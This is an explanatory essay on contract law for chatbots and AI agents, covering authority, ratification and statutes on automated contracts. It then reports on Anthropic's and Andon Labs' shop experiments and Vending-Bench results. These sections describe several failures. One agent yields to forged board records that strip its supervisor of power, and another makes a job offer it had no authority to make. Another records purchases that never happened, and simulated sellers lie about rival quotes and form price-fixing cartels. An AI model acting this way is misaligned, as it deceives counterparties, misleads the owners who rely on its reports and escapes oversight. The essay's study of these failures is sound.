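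Her argument works well for Quinn, which presented itself as "Quinn from BMW Toronto", named a price and booked the appointment. It is harder to apply to the British shop. Customers can reasonably expect a shop assistant to state prices correctly, but few would expect one to make up an 80 per cent discount after an hour of compliments. The customer may well have believed that the chatbot was acting for the shop but doubted that it was authorised to give such a discount.

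Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* gives a more detailed way to judge reliance. A chatbot invites little reliance when it gives office hours on a public page, but much more when it addresses a customer by name inside her own account and states her payment deadline. A warning that automated answers may contain errors is one fact to weigh, but it may count for little if the chatbot answers important questions without qualification and human help is hard to find. Hinojosa would not let businesses rely on boilerplate disclaimers at all.

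When a consumer's AI agent deals with a shop, the shop has to worry about the agent's authority. Pinsent Masons advises retailers to consider how they will verify what the agent's owner has allowed, because under English law the contract binds the owner only if the agent acted within its actual or apparent authority. A mandate, which is a signed, machine-readable record of what an owner has allowed an agent to buy or pay, could serve as evidence of that authority.

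Mondaq's article lists claims that may remain even when a chatbot clearly lacked authority, including misrepresentation, unfair or deceptive practices, and estoppel. Estoppel can stop someone from going back on a statement after another person has relied on it. Moffatt won without showing that the chatbot had authority to change Air Canada's refund policy.

### Adopting a deal afterwards

An owner can also ratify, or approve afterward, a deal that her agent had no authority to make. Her conduct can be enough, such as keeping the buyer's money after learning how the sale came about. The British owner avoided ratifying the sale by refunding the deposit. BMW Toronto's change of mind might count as ratification, but because Giacomelli accepted the reinstated offer, it is simpler to say that the two made a new contract.

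Ratification normally requires the owner to know the important facts, and she has to accept the deal as a whole. The seller of the desk cannot keep the $155 and strike out Friday delivery. If her agent's summary at 21:00 gives the price but leaves out the delivery, and she replies "Great, thanks," her reply should not count as ratification of the delivery promise. The buyer can still argue that the agent had apparent authority to make it. An inaccurate report from agent to owner, like those Pan and colleagues found in their experiment, can therefore leave her unsure what she has agreed to even after she thinks she has dealt with the matter.

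### Statutes on terms that nobody reviewed

Legislators dealt with unseen terms long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, is now law in every US state except New York, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Its section 14 has three rules, which Minnesota has enacted in the text published as Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Automated Transactions*:

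1. Two electronic agents can form a contract between their owners, even when nobody knew what the agents were doing or checked the terms they reached.
2. An electronic agent and a person can form a contract, including when the person does something she is free to refuse and has reason to know that it will make the agent complete the transaction.
3. The ordinary law that applies to the contract determines its terms.

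Under the first rule, an owner cannot avoid a contract by arguing that no human read the deal. The usual explanation is that the owner shows the intention contract law requires by deciding to program and use the machine. Ordinary law still governs offers, authority and mistakes, so not every message from a machine creates a contract.

The example in the second rule suits a checkout better than a negotiation, because someone who clicks "pay" knows that the software will complete the purchase. A person who writes "I could do $155" to a chatbot may not know whether it can complete a purchase, and she would have to rely on the general law of offer and acceptance.

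Ontario's equivalent would have governed much of the BMW dispute. The original text of the Government of Ontario's *Electronic Commerce Act, 2000* (2000) defines an electronic agent as a program that initiates an act or responds to one without review by an individual at the time, which describes Quinn well. Under section 20, such an agent can form a contract with an individual or another electronic agent.

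Section 21 of the same act protects only a person dealing with someone else's electronic agent. If she makes a material error and the agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it, she can escape the transaction, provided she notifies the other side promptly and does not keep a material benefit from what she received. BMW Toronto could not have used this section, because the error was on the side that had deployed the chatbot. It is less clear what happens when a consumer's own agent makes an error in dealing with a shop's agent, because the section covers errors by an individual and her agent is not one.

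South African law, as reproduced by Acts Online, presumes that a party using an electronic agent is bound by the terms, whether or not that party reviewed them. But the party dealing with the agent is bound only if a natural person on that side could have reviewed the terms before the agreement. The British shop owner would have found the first rule harsh, because he was away from his desk when the chatbot issued the code. But he, not the customer, had chosen to leave the chatbot running overnight.

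The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), addresses surprising results more directly. A model law is a template that has no force until a country enacts it. This one attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. However, the other side may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or could reasonably have known, that the user did not expect it.

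Both conditions have to be met, so an owner cannot avoid being bound just by showing that her agent surprised her. The British shop owner could probably meet the first, because her agent had worked normally for six months. The second would depend on how the customer understood his hour in the chat.

### When the counterparty should have known

The older doctrine for such cases is unilateral mistake, in which one side gets something important wrong and the other does not share the error. The mistaken side usually has to keep to the bargain. The main exception is when the other side knew of the mistake, on the principle that nobody should profit from an error he has noticed. American law extends the exception to a party who had reason to know of the mistake, but legal systems differ on this point.

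A price far from the market is the most obvious warning, and how the buyer obtained it is another. Giacomelli had little warning. The offer was 36 per cent above the dealer's own valuation, but he had not heard that valuation. A price that exactly pays off a loan may also look considerate to the borrower. The British customer, by contrast, had seen the checkout reject his code. If his own messages show that he was testing how far the chatbot would go, they would be strong evidence against him.

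The question is harder when the counterparty also uses software, because possibly nobody on either side has read the price. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered this in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where B2C2 traded using a computer program. In 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the market data, so B2C2's program used a fallback price that its programmer had set for when data were missing, and sold ether at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

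No human at B2C2 had seen the price when the trades took place, so the majority considered the programmer's state of mind from the time he wrote the program until the trades. He had not set the fallback price to exploit an error by the other side, so the doctrine of unilateral mistake did not undo the trades, and B2C2 won its contract claim. Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

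The majority tied its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. B2C2's programmer had typed the fallback price himself, so it made sense to ask what he had in mind. The owner of a language-model agent may have typed only "find me a cheap desk", and a court would learn little from her state of mind about a price she could not have predicted. Mance's approach is easier to apply to such agents, because the court asks how the deal would look to a reasonable person who learned of it. It also gives owners less reason to leave deals unread so that they can plead ignorance.

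### Whether a chatbot can be an agent in law

Lawyers disagree on whether the rules about agents apply to software. In law, an agent is normally a person who consents to act for the principal, owes duties and can be sued. None of this is true of a chatbot. McDermott Will & Emery's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) therefore concludes from the American Restatement that a chatbot is an instrumentality, a tool a person uses to make contracts, like a vending machine or a parking meter. The article compares the chatbot with a dog that starts making unauthorised trips to buy beer. The owner has to pay for the beer, although the dog was never legally an agent.

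Hinojosa thinks courts can apply apparent authority to chatbots without recognising them as legal persons or expanding agency law. Pinsent Masons likewise says that AI systems have no legal personality in England, but that the contracts they conclude will have to rely on agency principles. One argument for this approach is that these disputes are between the owner and the counterparty, so it hardly matters whether the software consented to its role. Treating the chatbot as a person in its own right, as Air Canada's defence did, is dangerous because the owner could then blame a party with no money.

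The two approaches usually give the customer the same result. McDermott Will & Emery also make the result depend on whether customers reasonably understand the chatbot to be authorised, which is close to the test for apparent authority. The difference matters when something has gone wrong. A human agent who overspends may owe the owner the excess, as Riedl and Desai explain, and one who claims authority she lacks may have to compensate the counterparty. A chatbot can pay neither of them, so if the owner is not liable, the customer bears the whole loss. This is a reason to hold owners to a fairly strict standard.

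A second disagreement concerns assent. A seller who tells her agent to "sell my desk, listed at $200" has not considered selling it for $120, let alone agreed to. If a contract requires a meeting of minds, a sale at that price lacks one. The usual reply is that courts judge agreement by outward conduct, and that people often bind themselves to terms they have not read, such as when they sign a long form or give an employee broad authority. Section 14 also supports this reply.

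But that section dates from a time when a program's terms generally followed from rules someone had written. An order for more stock at the supplier's list price was in a sense a decision the owner had made in advance. A price of $120 doesn't follow from the instruction "sell my desk", and the same agent with the same prompt might hold out for $170 on another day. Kolt's point about incomplete instructions also applies, since software may not fill the gaps as a sensible human agent would.

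The seller chose to let an agent speak for her, and the buyer reasonably believed what it told him. That is a better reason for holding her to the $120 price than saying she assented to it, which seems strained. It also explains where her responsibility should stop, since the buyer's belief becomes less reasonable as the price becomes more unusual.

### One table at three prices

Suppose a furniture shop pays its supplier $1,400 for an oak table and lists it at $2,000. The prompt for the shop's chatbot allows discounts of up to 10 per cent, so the price floor is $1,800. The chatbot appears on the shop's website as "sales assistant" and can send order confirmations. One evening a buyer asks for a better price, the chatbot makes an offer, the buyer accepts, and the chatbot sends a confirmation. The shop's owner reads the chat at nine the next morning.

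| Agreed price | Actual authority | Apparent authority | Reason to know of a mistake | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,700 (15 per cent off) | No, $100 below the floor | Yes | None | The shop has to sell |
| $600 (70 per cent off) | No, $1,200 below the floor | Doubtful | Depends on the chat and the shop's other offers | Uncertain |
| $1 | No | No | Obvious | The shop can refuse |

At $1,700 the owner has little basis for disputing the sale. Shops often give 15 per cent off, and the buyer could not see the price floor. Section 14, or its equivalent elsewhere, would defeat the complaint that nobody at the shop had approved the price. The shop still makes $300 over what it paid for the table, and the owner's real grievance is with the chatbot or whoever set it up.

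If the chatbot agrees to sell a $2,000 table for $1, every doctrine favours the shop. No reasonable buyer would think that a sales assistant was allowed to sell at that price, and any buyer would realise that something had gone wrong. The written confirmation does not help the buyer, and neither does getting the chatbot to add that the deal is legally binding, because the owner did nothing to suggest that the chatbot could make such a deal.

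The result at $600 depends on facts beyond the price. If the website advertises a clearance sale with up to 75 per cent off, the buyer can easily believe in the discount, and the shop will probably have to honour it. If he spent an hour flattering the chatbot, watched the figure fall from $1,800 and told a friend that he had broken it, he had every reason to know the price was a mistake. A buyer who asked once, was surprised by the answer and said yes falls between these cases. American courts could reasonably differ over him, and a court that required actual knowledge of the mistake might well side with him.

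How much the buyer can recover depends on the type of claim. If the $600 contract stands and he has to buy the same table elsewhere for $2,000, his loss is $1,400. If there is no contract but the chatbot negligently misled him, damages should put him back where he was before, and he may have spent only $80 on hiring a van. So a shop in this position would much rather admit to giving wrong information than to making a promise.

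Timing also matters in the $600 case. If the shop cancels within minutes, as BMW Toronto tried to do, the buyer may have lost only a bargain. By nine the next morning, he may have paid for the van and sold his old table, and the shop will find it harder to persuade a court that undoing the sale is fair to him.

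## Anthropic's office shop: an agent that set its own prices

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, deliberately gave an agent the job of bargaining, which the dealer in Toronto and the shop in Britain never meant their chatbots to do. For about a month in the spring of 2025, a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office and set all the prices. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, set up the shop with Anthropic and kept it stocked. The customers were Anthropic employees, many of whom enjoyed finding out what the agent would agree to.

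### What the agent decided and what the owners saw

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the report on this first phase, describes a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices at the checkout, and send emails to order goods or ask for physical help. The British shop's checkout had rejected the discount code that the chatbot made up, but Claudius controlled both the chat and the checkout, so the checkout would not block a bad discount.

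Claudius worked from a prompt in which it owned the business, had the task of making a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The real owners were Anthropic and Andon Labs. The part of the prompt that Anthropic published contains no price floor, minimum margin or rule about discounts, so a sale below cost was a failure at the task but didn't break a stated limit.

Claudius's emails to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler without telling the agent, so a human knew about each order before the goods arrived. But customers could read a price in Slack as soon as Claudius wrote it, and Anthropic describes no step at which a person approved the price first. The staff running the experiment could also read the chat, but by then the customer could already see the price.

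### Tungsten cubes and a staff discount

One employee asked, as a joke, for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Others wanted one too, and Claudius began taking orders for what it called "specialty metal items". It quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, so it sold potentially high-margin goods at a loss. The shop's net worth fell most sharply when Claudius bought a large batch of cubes that it later sold for less than it had paid.

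Claudius also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind, and passed up about $85. It raised a price because of high demand only once all month, when it increased Sumo Citrus, a kind of mandarin, from $2.50 to $2.95. It charged $3.00 for Coke Zero beside a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

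Customers who argued for discounts usually won some concession. According to Anthropic, employees talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes, and many others then used those codes to lower the prices it had already quoted them. It also gave some items away for free, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube.

Claudius also offered Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount. One employee pointed out that they made up 99 per cent of its customers. Suppose a snack costs the shop $3 and normally sells for $4. The discount cuts the price to $3, so if every employee uses it, the shop makes $1 of profit on a hundred sales. Claudius replied that the employee had made an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

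Claudius also set bad terms that had nothing to do with price. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. On 1 April it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

### Helpful to the wrong side

Developers train assistants like Claude to help the person writing to them. In a shop, that person is the customer, who is on the other side of the deal from the owner. Anthropic speculates that this training made Claudius far too willing to immediately grant requests, such as for discounts. An owner can write "make a profit" in the prompt but is absent from the conversations, where customers keep giving new reasons why they deserve a lower price.

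The staff discount fits this explanation well, because Claudius agreed with the objection to it and then went back to giving it. Claudius's refusals also fit. It turned employees down when they tried to order sensitive items or get instructions for making harmful substances, but a discount does no obvious harm to anyone in the conversation.

Eagerness to please does not explain the Irn-Bru offer well. An agent that wanted above all to please would have ordered the drink, since the customer was asking for it and would have paid more than six times its price. A simpler explanation for the cubes is that Claudius did not know what they cost. Poor memory may partly explain why it went back to giving discounts, because the model could not read the shop's whole history at once and relied on its own notes. Anthropic attributes many of the mistakes to missing tools and loose prompts. A human shopkeeper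 might also have been lenient with these customers, because they worked for one of the shop's owners.

### Costs, checklists and newer models

The next round of changes helped to separate these explanations. In December, Anthropic's second report titled *Project Vend* (2025) described how the company and Andon Labs had rebuilt the shop. They moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5, rewrote its instructions and gave it software for tracking customers and orders. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for an item. It could also compare suppliers in a web browser and collect a customer's money before ordering. The two companies did not train a model specially for shopkeeping or add new defences against manipulation.

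They also required Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before it gave a quote for a new product. Prices tended to go up and waits got longer, but both became more realistic, and Anthropic counts this among the changes that mattered most. Under a similar rule, an agent selling the desk would have looked up the price of a van before it promised delivery on Friday.

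As the phase went on, the business largely stopped having weeks with a negative profit margin. It also added a second machine in San Francisco and expanded to New York and London, though Anthropic joked that a company that could not reliably make a profit on even its most popular items might not be ready to expand abroad.

Claudius now set sensible prices for customers who dealt in good faith, which suggests that ignorance of costs had caused many of the early losses. It was still easy to trick, and some employees tried to buy gold bars from it below the market price. This is to be expected if its eagerness to please came from training, since a list of costs and a web browser would not reduce that eagerness. The evidence is weak, though, because Anthropic changed the models, prompts and tools over the same months, and many employees had grown tired of pressing for deals by the end.

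### A manager that usually said yes

Anthropic's other remedy was a second agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius reported to it in a Slack channel the two shared. In one message, Cash said that every financial decision needed its approval and that every price had to give a margin of at least 50 per cent. If the margin is a share of the selling price, a snack that cost the shop $3 had to sell for at least $6.

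After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of items given away fell by half. Cash turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but it approved about eight for each one it refused, which implies more than 800 approvals. Refunds meanwhile tripled and store credits doubled.

These last two changes could have cancelled the savings, because a shop loses the whole price on a refund but only part of it on a discount. The table applies Anthropic's measured proportions to an invented shop.

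| Concession, with an assumed cost each | Before the manager | With the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts, $10 | 100, costing $1,000 | 20, costing $200 |
| Items given away, $20 | 10, costing $200 | 5, costing $100 |
| Refunds, $40 | 10, costing $400 | 30, costing $1,200 |
| Store credits, $20 | 10, costing $200 | 20, costing $400 |
| Total | $1,800 | $1,900 |

This shop grants far fewer discounts but ends up $100 worse off. If it had started with five refunds rather than ten, its total would have been $1,300 instead of $1,600, so the result depends on amounts that Anthropic did not report. Anthropic concluded that the business may have begun to make money despite its chief executive.

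Agreeing to eight in nine requests might have been right if most were reasonable, such as refunds for goods that never came. Anthropic does not say how many deserved approval, so the high rate alone does not show that the manager was lax. The rule that Claudius had to ask may also have led it to propose fewer discounts, since it had to justify each one to someone.

A bigger problem with Cash was that it made the same kinds of mistake as the agent it supervised. Both ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. Suppose a shop agent gives in to 20 of every 100 unreasonable requests. A reviewer with unrelated weaknesses might let through one in five of those, or four bad deals, while a reviewer swayed by the same arguments as the agent would let through all 20.

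An engineer asked to fix a price in advance for a large amount of onions in January. Cash agreed and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. In January the engineer would buy the onions directly from a supplier. If the price had risen by then, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it had fallen, the engineer would pay the shop. At $0.80 a pound, the top of the range Cash had found, the shop would have owed $60. Neither agent noticed that a 1958 US law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts. A second employee told them, and Cash called off the deal, but by then the engineer had the terms in writing.

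Cash was also unreliable with figures. It told Claudius that after sales of $2,649.20, they needed another $12,287.25 to reach a $15,000 target, but the correct figure was $12,350.80. When left alone overnight, the two agents sometimes wrote to each other for hours about "eternal transcendence", and neither brought the conversation back to the shop until Anthropic changed their prompts.

A rule requiring the manager's approval also did not stop Claudius from making offers. After an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius in effect invited her to become its security officer and started negotiating a wage. It offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Claudius wrote that the chief executive would have to approve the hire, but only after another employee objected that it had no authority to hire anyone. An owner relying on the rule would have assumed that no such offer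 could go out without approval.

A third agent was more useful than Cash, the manager. It designed and sold custom clothing and other branded goods, many at a decent profit, and left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink. Anthropic credits the clear division of work. In this shop, adding an agent to take over part of the job helped more than adding one to approve Claudius's decisions. Anthropic did not try a manager built on a different company's model, or one told to look for reasons to refuse, and either might have done better than Cash.

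### The newsroom trial

Anthropic's employees eventually lost interest in tricking Claudius, so the company lent it to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters tested the setups from both phases. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), which draws on the newspaper's account, says nearly 70 journalists took part over Slack. They twice got Claudius to cut every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, which the shop gave away. By the end, the shop was more than $1,000 in the red.

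The first time, the journalists appealed to political ideals. The second time, they presented forged company records in which the board had suspended the AI supervisor's powers. Claudius's information about its supervisor came from its messages, so a convincing document in the same chat could lead it to disregard the supervisor's authority. Something similar had happened at Anthropic, where an employee's unsupported claim about a vote led Claudius to announce that a colleague named Mihir was the new chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to take back control and give the post to Cash, whom they had already chosen for it. If the checkout had refused any price cut that Cash had not approved, customers would have had to persuade Cash as well, though its record suggests that this might have been easy.

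Journalists looking for a good story push harder than people buying a drink, so the trial is weak evidence of how often ordinary customers would try this. But when an agent can change a shop's prices, as Claudius could, one customer who succeeds can lower them for everyone. The whole newsroom benefited when Claudius changed the prices at the checkout, whereas the British customer spent an hour on a discount only for himself.

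### A shop without price tags

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said at a business conference in June 2026 that the office shop now does so well he doubts humans could do much better. Lichtenberg (2026) reported the claim for Fortune magazine in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, but gave no profit figures to support it.

Before the conference, about 25 Fortune journalists tried to make a newer Andon agent called Vendo misbehave. Its task was to buy supplies for attendees. One journalist sent it a forged letter on hotel notepaper saying that a request had official approval, and Vendo still refused. This does not clearly show progress since the Wall Street Journal trial, because the journalists had been asking for things like firearms and marijuana, which even the first Claudius refused to supply. The test did not show whether Vendo would have resisted a forged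 document about a discount. Vendo also lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they were not, so an owner who checked its notes would have believed those goods were on their way.

Andon Labs also opened a real shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. An agent called Luna has managed it since April 2026. The founders took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and SFist (2026) reports that its only instructions were to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. Luna decides what to sell and how much to charge, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

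The goods have no price tags. To learn what something costs, a customer picks up a phone connected to an iPad and asks Luna, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article based on New York Times reporting. Luna compliments the choice and names a price, such as $28 for a printed mug, $14 for a handful of pistachios or $10 for a bar of soap. A customer can therefore learn a price before anyone at Andon Labs does, and has no tag to check it against. The published accounts do not mention haggling or whether two customers who ask about the same mug hear the same price.

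In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, Luna writes that it makes most of its daily decisions, including pricing, without human input. It asks the founders, whom it calls "the Board", when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. An agent's description of its own habits is weak evidence, but if this one is accurate, Luna decides when it is unsure enough to ask, and it will not ask about a wrong price it is confident in.

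By late April the shop had lost about $13,000, and Luna calculated that it needed to earn around $500 a day to break even, according to a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. It was still losing money in September, when Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local reporter's account of a shop with no customers. These losses look different from Claudius's. High prices may be part of the problem, but so may the rent and a stock with a lot of candles. The reported mistakes at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm also concern buying. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) notes that the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove.

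### From soft sellers to hard ones

More recent models have run simulated shops, where Andon Labs can measure their pricing more closely. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000, Futurism reported. In a version with rival machines at the same location, it formed a cartel to fix prices.

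By the summer, Claude models in these tests were much less soft than Claudius. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price. In the company's other business simulations, it joined price-fixing schemes in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 also invented rival quotes, and that it paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds over six runs. It finished with an average balance of $11,182, the highest of the three models in its test, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

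The trend has not been steady. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Opus 4.8 avoided the deception seen in other recent Claude models but negotiated worse. It also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, and in one run it spent over $9,000 on a worthless "membership".

Training for helpfulness does not always make models give in to customers. Anthropic trains all these models as assistants, yet Opus 5 was very reluctant to give refunds. The concessions of 2025 therefore seem to depend on the model, the instructions and the setting as much as on helpfulness in general. It is also easier to be firm in the simulations, because the customers are not colleagues who chat with the agent all day. Nobody has published a repeat of the newsroom trial with one of the tougher models.

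An agent that bargains harder can also commit its owner to agreements she would never have made. In the test with Opus 5, the three agents could email one another, and all were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later proposed similar arrangements. In a real market, all three machines' owners could have faced a legal claim over an agreement none of them had read.

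## Anthropic's Project Deal: 186 sales with no sign-off

In December 2025 Anthropic put agents on both sides of the bargain, whereas Claudius had haggled with people. For one week, Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees in the San Francisco office. The owners had no say between a short interview at the start and the handover of the goods at the end. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), published the following April, reports that the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

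All 69 participants had volunteered and knew that their colleagues' agents would be bargaining too, so the questions of authority that arose at BMW Toronto hardly came up. The two simpler questions left were whether unsupervised agents get good terms and whether their owners can tell.

### Interviews, budgets and four markets

Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and for how much, what they might buy and what they would pay, and how their agent should behave. The answers shaped the agent's prompt. Brian wanted his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while Mark did not want coworkers to think of him as a haggler. Rowan asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck.

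Every agent had $100 to spend. Anthropic later paid out that amount, plus what the agent had earned and minus what it had spent, as a gift card.

The market was a Slack channel. Software gave the agents turns in random order, and on its turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents bargained in ordinary language, with no fixed protocol. Four such markets ran in parallel.

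| Market | Models | Visible to employees on Slack | Owners exchanged the goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | All Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Run B | Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, at random | Yes | No |
| Run C | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, at random | No | No |
| Run D | All Opus 4.5 | No | No |

Opus 4.5 was then the company's most capable model and Haiku 4.5 its smallest. One market could have shown that agents can trade, but not how much the model matters. If Opus agents had sold at higher prices than Haiku agents, their owners might have had better things to sell. With several markets, each model could offer the same item under the same instructions. In Runs B and C, every participant had an even chance of getting either model. Running each kind of market twice made it less likely that a few odd negotiations would be mistaken for a difference between the models.

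Only Run A was real, and participants learned this only after completing a survey about all four runs. Every agent in Run A used Opus, so nobody lost real money by having the weaker model.

Employees could read Runs A and B while the agents were bargaining, so some owners may have seen their terms within minutes. They still could not change or refuse them.

### What the agents told each other

The agents had more than 500 items to trade. Each deal involved two owners, so the average participant was party to between five and six deals in Run A.

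In an all-Opus market, Rowan's agent posted that it was looking for a bike of any kind. Celine's agent offered a folding bike, about ten years old and in need of some repair, for around $75. Rowan's agent proposed $55, Celine's suggested $65, and Rowan's accepted. Two people might have settled the price in much the same way.

But Rowan's agent had also announced in its first message that it had up to $100 for the right bike. Celine's agent asked for less than that anyway. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) uses Project Deal to introduce the problem with such disclosures, which is that an agent needs its owner's limit to decide when to walk away, but the other side can use the same figure against the owner.

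Mikaela's agent also disclosed its limit. Mikaela had allowed it to buy one thing for under $5 as a present for itself. It offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and mentioned the $5 limit in the same message. In the exchange Anthropic published, the seller's agent replied enthusiastically and did not ask for more. The script in Liu's tests would have asked for more, because it fully exploited any such disclosure.

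Agents also made things up about their owners. One agent offered a free day with its owner's dog. The agent that replied apologised for a delay, saying it had been busy moving into a new home and now had a chair that was a conversation starter. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The two owners went ahead with the outing, so the invention did no harm, but in a sale the buyer might rely on an invented detail.

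### What the stronger model was worth

In the two mixed markets, participants with an Opus agent completed an average of 2.07 more deals than those with a Haiku agent (p = 0.001). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Items were also 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell with an Opus agent, but this result was not quite significant (p = 0.057).

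For prices, the simplest comparison uses the 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through each model. Opus got $3.64 more for them on average. This leaves out which model the buyer had, so Anthropic also fitted a regression to all 782 sales in the four markets. In simplified form it is

price = item effect + market effect + 2.68 × *S* − 2.45 × *B*

where *S* is 1 if the seller's agent was Opus and 0 if it was Haiku, and *B* is the same for the buyer's agent. The item effect absorbs whatever makes a snowboard dearer than a book. The other numbers mean that an Opus agent got its owner $2.68 more per item when selling and saved $2.45 when buying.

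Suppose two Haiku agents would trade a lamp at $20. If the seller switches to Opus, the estimated price rises to $22.68. If only the buyer switches, it falls to $17.55. If both switch, it is $20.23, because the two advantages almost cancel. On price, then, an owner with the better model gains mainly at the expense of an owner without it.

These estimates are uncertain. The p-values are 0.030 for the seller estimate and 0.015 for the buyer estimate, which imply 95 per cent confidence intervals of roughly $0.30 to $5 and $0.50 to $4.40. The sales were also not a random sample of possible matches between buyers and sellers, and Anthropic acknowledges that the regression might overstate the effect if Opus agents found better opportunities.

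Across all four markets the median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05. The seller's average difference of $2.68 is 22 per cent of the median but 13 per cent of the mean. The mean is the fairer comparison because the $2.68 is also a mean, which a few large differences can raise. An average participant in Run A made about 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases. At that rate, using Haiku instead of Opus would have cost an owner about $14 over the week, not counting any deals Haiku failed to make.

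Some of the individual differences were much larger. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, attracted several bidders and sold it for $65, while Haiku asked $40 and came down to $35. When Celine's agent was Haiku, the folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $38 instead of $65. That $27 difference is ten times the average effect, but it comes from only one pair of sales. A language model can haggle differently each time it runs, so some of the difference may be luck.

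Opus agents sold to Haiku agents at an average price of $24.18 and to other Opus agents at $18.63, but these averages cover different goods, and Haiku agents may simply have bought more expensive things. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the regression's estimate of the effect of the buyer's model.

The choice of model also matters in laboratory studies. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) concluded that people with less capable agents lose money to those with stronger ones. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), agents dealing with suppliers kept between 59.6% (Kimi K2.6) and 81.1% (Claude Opus 4.7) of the bargaining range.

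### Owners who saw the terms and did not notice

After the bargaining, Anthropic showed the 69 participants their results from all four markets and surveyed them. Of these, 61 started the survey and 52 finished it. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06, both almost exactly at the midpoint. Owners were 0.217 points more satisfied with their deals on a seven-point scale when they had Opus agents, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.378).

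Participants also ranked their four bundles of purchases and sales from best to worst. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus bundle higher and 11 the Haiku bundle. If the model made no difference to people's preferences, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time (p = 0.345).

With only 28 people, the ranking is compatible with owners noticing no difference and with a fair number of them noticing one. The split would have had to reach 20 to 8 to be significant. Even if 70 per cent of owners in general preferred their results with Opus, a sample this size would show a significant preference only about half the time.

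The fairness ratings may be weaker evidence than they look, because Anthropic describes the ends of the scale only as "one party" and "the other". If these were the seller and the buyer, an owner whose Haiku agent sold for too little and bought for too much would have rated some deals below 4 and others above it, and the average could still have been 4. The satisfaction ratings do not have this problem, and they show no clear difference either.

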